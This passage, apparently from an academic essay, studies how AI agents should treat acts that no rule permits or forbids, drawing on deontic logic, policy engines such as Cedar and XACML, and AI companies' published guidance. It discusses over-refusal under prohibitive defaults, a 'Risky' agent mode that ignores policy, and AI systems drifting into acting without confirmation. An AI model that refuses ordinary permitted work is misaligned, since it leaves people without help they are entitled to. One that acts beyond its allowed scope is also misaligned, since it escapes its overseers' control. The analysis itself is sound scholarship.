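- It is *weakly compliant* if the policy does not entail, for any elementary action, that the action is not permitted.
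- It is *non-compliant* if the policy entails, for each elementary action, that the action is not permitted.

For single actions, the first two definitions closely match strong and weak permission. Inclezan adapts an example from Gelfond and Lobo in which military officers may not command a mission they have authorized, but colonels may. Another rule requires officers to command a mission if a superior orders it. Suppose a captain commands a mission that somebody else authorized, without being ordered to. No rule permits or forbids this, so it is weakly but not strongly compliant. Under a prohibitive default, the captain would be breaking the rules.

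Inclezan's program detects gaps like this and distinguishes two kinds. Either no rule mentions the action, or some rules do but their conditions do not hold. The captain's case is the second kind, because some rules mention taking command. XACML returns NotApplicable in both cases, although they should be handled differently. When rules mention an action, their author has at least thought about it and may have left the remaining cases open on purpose.

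The match with von Wright's notions is imperfect for three reasons. First, AOPL does not treat "not permitted to do it" as equivalent to "obliged not to do it". If a rule obliges an agent not to cross on a red light but no rule denies permission to cross, crossing is weakly compliant with the permission rules but violates the obligation rules. An agent may also be obliged to do what another rule does not permit, as when a superior orders an officer to command a mission that the officer authorized. Policy writers can rule out the first discrepancy by adding two rules that make the notions equivalent.

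Second, combined actions can fall between the categories. An assistant that discloses an appointment time and a diagnosis together is neither weakly compliant nor non-compliant, because one disclosure is prohibited and the other is permitted.

The third reason is that rules can conflict. If one rule normally permits an action, another normally prohibits it, and neither has priority, the program has two solutions, one containing the permission and the other the prohibition. A policy entails only what holds in every solution, so it does not entail the prohibition, and the action is weakly compliant. Governatori and Rotolo reached a similar result when they let two conflicting duties produce weak permissions. *Autonomous Agents and Policy Compliance* (Tummala and Inclezan 2025) uses a stricter definition, under which an act counts as unmentioned only if it is neither permitted nor prohibited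 in any solution. The disputed action then belongs to no category, which seems a better description than weak compliance when somebody has forbidden the action.

An agent can use these categories to choose a plan. Harders and Inclezan had earlier defined three modes of behaviour for this purpose. A Safe agent never takes a prohibited action and prefers plans with the highest percentage of explicitly permitted actions. A Normal agent also avoids prohibited actions but looks for the shortest plan first. A Risky agent ignores the policy.

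The Safe mode is an alternative to a closure rule. It lets the agent take an action the policy doesn't mention, but only if no other plan has a higher percentage of explicitly permitted actions. This percentage is a questionable measure because, if longer plans are available, an agent could raise it by adding pointless permitted actions to a plan with one doubtful step, without making that step any less doubtful.

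Tummala and Inclezan replace these modes with penalties, because an agent may need to break a rule in an emergency and some violations are worse than others. In a simulated town, for example, a speeding driver receives one to three penalty points, depending on how far the car exceeds the limit. An agent in emergency mode minimizes time first and penalties second, while an agent in non-emergency mode does the reverse. For one journey, the emergency plan takes 30 units of time and incurs 15 points, and the non-emergency plan takes 67 units and incurs none.

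Only prohibitions and obligations can carry penalties. An action that nobody has mentioned therefore costs the same as one with an explicit permission, namely nothing, and the planner no longer distinguishes between them. In one set of 14 tests, the new planner took less than half a second where the old one took two to four. Tummala and Inclezan attribute the improvement to simpler measures, since the old planner had to calculate such things as the percentage of explicitly permitted actions. (In the simulated town the new planner was much slower, because it also had to optimize driving speeds.)

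The tests also show what an agent may do where no rule applies. Under the old modes, a Normal agent might drive at 5 miles per hour where the limit was 25. None of the listed rules forbids driving too slowly, but doing so could provoke other drivers into dangerous behavior. The new planner avoids this without another rule by penalizing the time taken.

### Reasons for choosing a default

Cedar's documentation defends denial by default by saying that it makes policies easier to understand. Only a permit policy can grant access, so readers need to know only what each policy says, not what it leaves out. But the same would be true of a language in which only a forbid policy could refuse access. The better argument is that forgetting a rule in Cedar usually causes a legitimate request to fail, whereas forgetting a prohibition under a permissive default lets an illegitimate one through.

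Requests can also slip past a prohibition that does exist. OASIS warns against treating NotApplicable as Permit, as many web servers do, because there are several ways to write the same address. Suppose the clinic forbids access to the folder "/diagnoses". A request for "/public/../diagnoses" leads to the same folder, but a simple comparison of the two texts finds no match, so the prohibition does not apply. OASIS considers the permissive default safe only in a closed environment, where every program writes its requests exactly as the policy expects. (It adds that a guard must in any case deny access without an explicit Permit, which contradicts its own description of permit-biased guards.)

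AI agents make closed environments harder to maintain because they compose their own requests and often acquire new tools. Von Wright's point that no inventory of acts can be complete is therefore relevant to them. Under a permissive default, an agent could use a new tool before anyone had considered what the tool might do. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* describes default denial for agents on Amazon's platform, where every action requires a matching permit policy. These policies can depend on the details of a tool call as well as the tool being called. This matters because even a complete list of tools doesn't list every act they make possible. An agent with permission to run any command on a computer can do many things that nobody foresaw, and default denial will block none of them.

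A broad permission with exceptions is risky for the same reason. OASIS gives the example of a company where everyone in the engineering department except secretaries may change the source code. If the department merges with another whose secretaries have the title "administrative assistant", those secretaries can change the code too. The default does not protect the code, because the general permission already covers them.

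The main drawback of a prohibitive default is that somebody has to write down every permission, including those that seem too obvious to mention. One of AgenticRei's example policies prohibits a payments agent from making large payments on its own and permits payments that the treasury has approved. It does not explicitly permit small payments without approval, so the default blocks them, although Joshi and colleagues present the policy as a limit on large payments.

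Rules written for people tend to rely on readers to fill in unstated permissions. *PolicyKG* (Kaewsawee, Silpasuwanchai and Anutariya, 2026) identifies 443 rules in the policies of an Asian university: 308 obligations, 75 permissions and 60 prohibitions. Even if each obligation also counts as a permission, these rules can cover only a small part of what students and staff do every day. An agent that applied them with a prohibitive default would refuse most of it. Translating the rules automatically could also lose permissions that are stated. On a collection of lease clauses, the paper's language-model program missed almost all the permissions, partly because leases use "shall be entitled to" where the university's policies use "may".

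How much these costs matter depends on what the agent is doing. Let p be the probability that the authority would object to an unmentioned act. Let h be the harm if the agent does it against the authority's wishes, and r the loss if the agent refuses to do it when the authority would have approved. Acting has the lower expected cost if

p × h < (1 − p) × r, or equivalently p < r / (r + h).

If sending the insurer a summary against the clinic's wishes is four times as bad as wrongly refusing (for example, h = 20 and r = 5), the assistant should send it only if the chance of an objection is below 20 per cent. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50 per cent. But a default applies to all unmentioned acts, so it has to be based on what is likely across the whole group. This is a reason to use different defaults for different kinds of act. Olson and colleagues use one default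 for sensitive acts and another for simple ones, and von Wright does the same for the exercise of delegated authority and ordinary conduct.

A wrong denial is also easier to discover than a wrong permission. An insurer who does not receive a summary will complain, and the clinic can then write a permission, whereas a patient may never learn that the clinic's assistant has disclosed something. But frequent refusals put pressure on administrators to grant more than they should. Joshi and colleagues describe financial firms that introduced AI systems to aid human decisions and then gradually relaxed the confirmation requirements, until the systems were acting on their own under rules meant for a cautious trial.

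An agent can often ask instead of acting or refusing. If asking counts as a loss of 1 in the example above, it is better than sending the summary when p is above 5 per cent and better than refusing when p is below 80 per cent, so the assistant should ask whenever p is between those values. A "yes" from the clinic would also make sending the summary strongly permitted and a "no" would forbid it, which neither default can do. The assistant may then not need to ask about the next request of this kind.

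Asking works best if the engine reports gaps separately from intended denials. An agent that receives only Deny has to ask about every refusal, including the intended ones, or about none. With NotApplicable or DEFAULT-DENY, it can ask the clinic about the summary without questioning the ban on disclosing diagnoses. But the manager may be unreachable until after the invitation lapses at noon, and people who receive dozens of requests a day may start approving them without reading them.

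### Guidance from AI companies

Policy engines control what an agent's software can do. Language model developers also write guidance on how their models should behave, and that guidance too has to deal with situations that no rule covers.

The September 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec requires an assistant acting autonomously to stay within a scope shared with the user, including which side effects the assistant may cause and when it must stop for approval. OpenAI recognizes that nobody can list every prohibited action, so it expects the assistant to respect reasonable unstated limits. Von Wright started from almost the same premise but concluded that unlisted acts are not forbidden. OpenAI's conclusion is closer to Ross's account of the six-year-old smoker, who lives under wide but indefinite restrictions.

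Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, generally favors good judgment over strict rules. If a user asks for something that the instructions from the business using Claude neither cover nor exclude, Claude should usually help, as long as doing so fits the spirit of those instructions. The constitution suggests that pausing autonomous work for human confirmation is most likely to be worth the delay just before a potentially destructive step. It also contains a short list of absolute prohibitions and states that Claude can always comply with all of them by refusing. This is possible because they forbid only acts, never forbearances. Von Wright needed the same restriction to make prohibitive closure consistent.

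Neither document contains a closure rule in the strict sense, which would treat all unmentioned acts alike. Under either company's guidance, whether an unmentioned act is permitted can depend on what the user or the business would want. Anthropic's presumption in favour of helping comes closest to permissive closure, but it does not apply when helping would go against the spirit of the instructions. The guidance is more like Dworkin's view of the law because it relies on general principles where no specific rule applies, and it is open to Ryding's reply that people may disagree about what the principles require.

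A model's judgment about an act can differ from a policy engine's default. Claude might conclude that a clinic would be happy for it to send an insurer a summary, and try to send it. If the clinic used Cedar and had written no policy about summaries, the engine would deny the request, and the summary would not be sent until somebody at the clinic gave permission.
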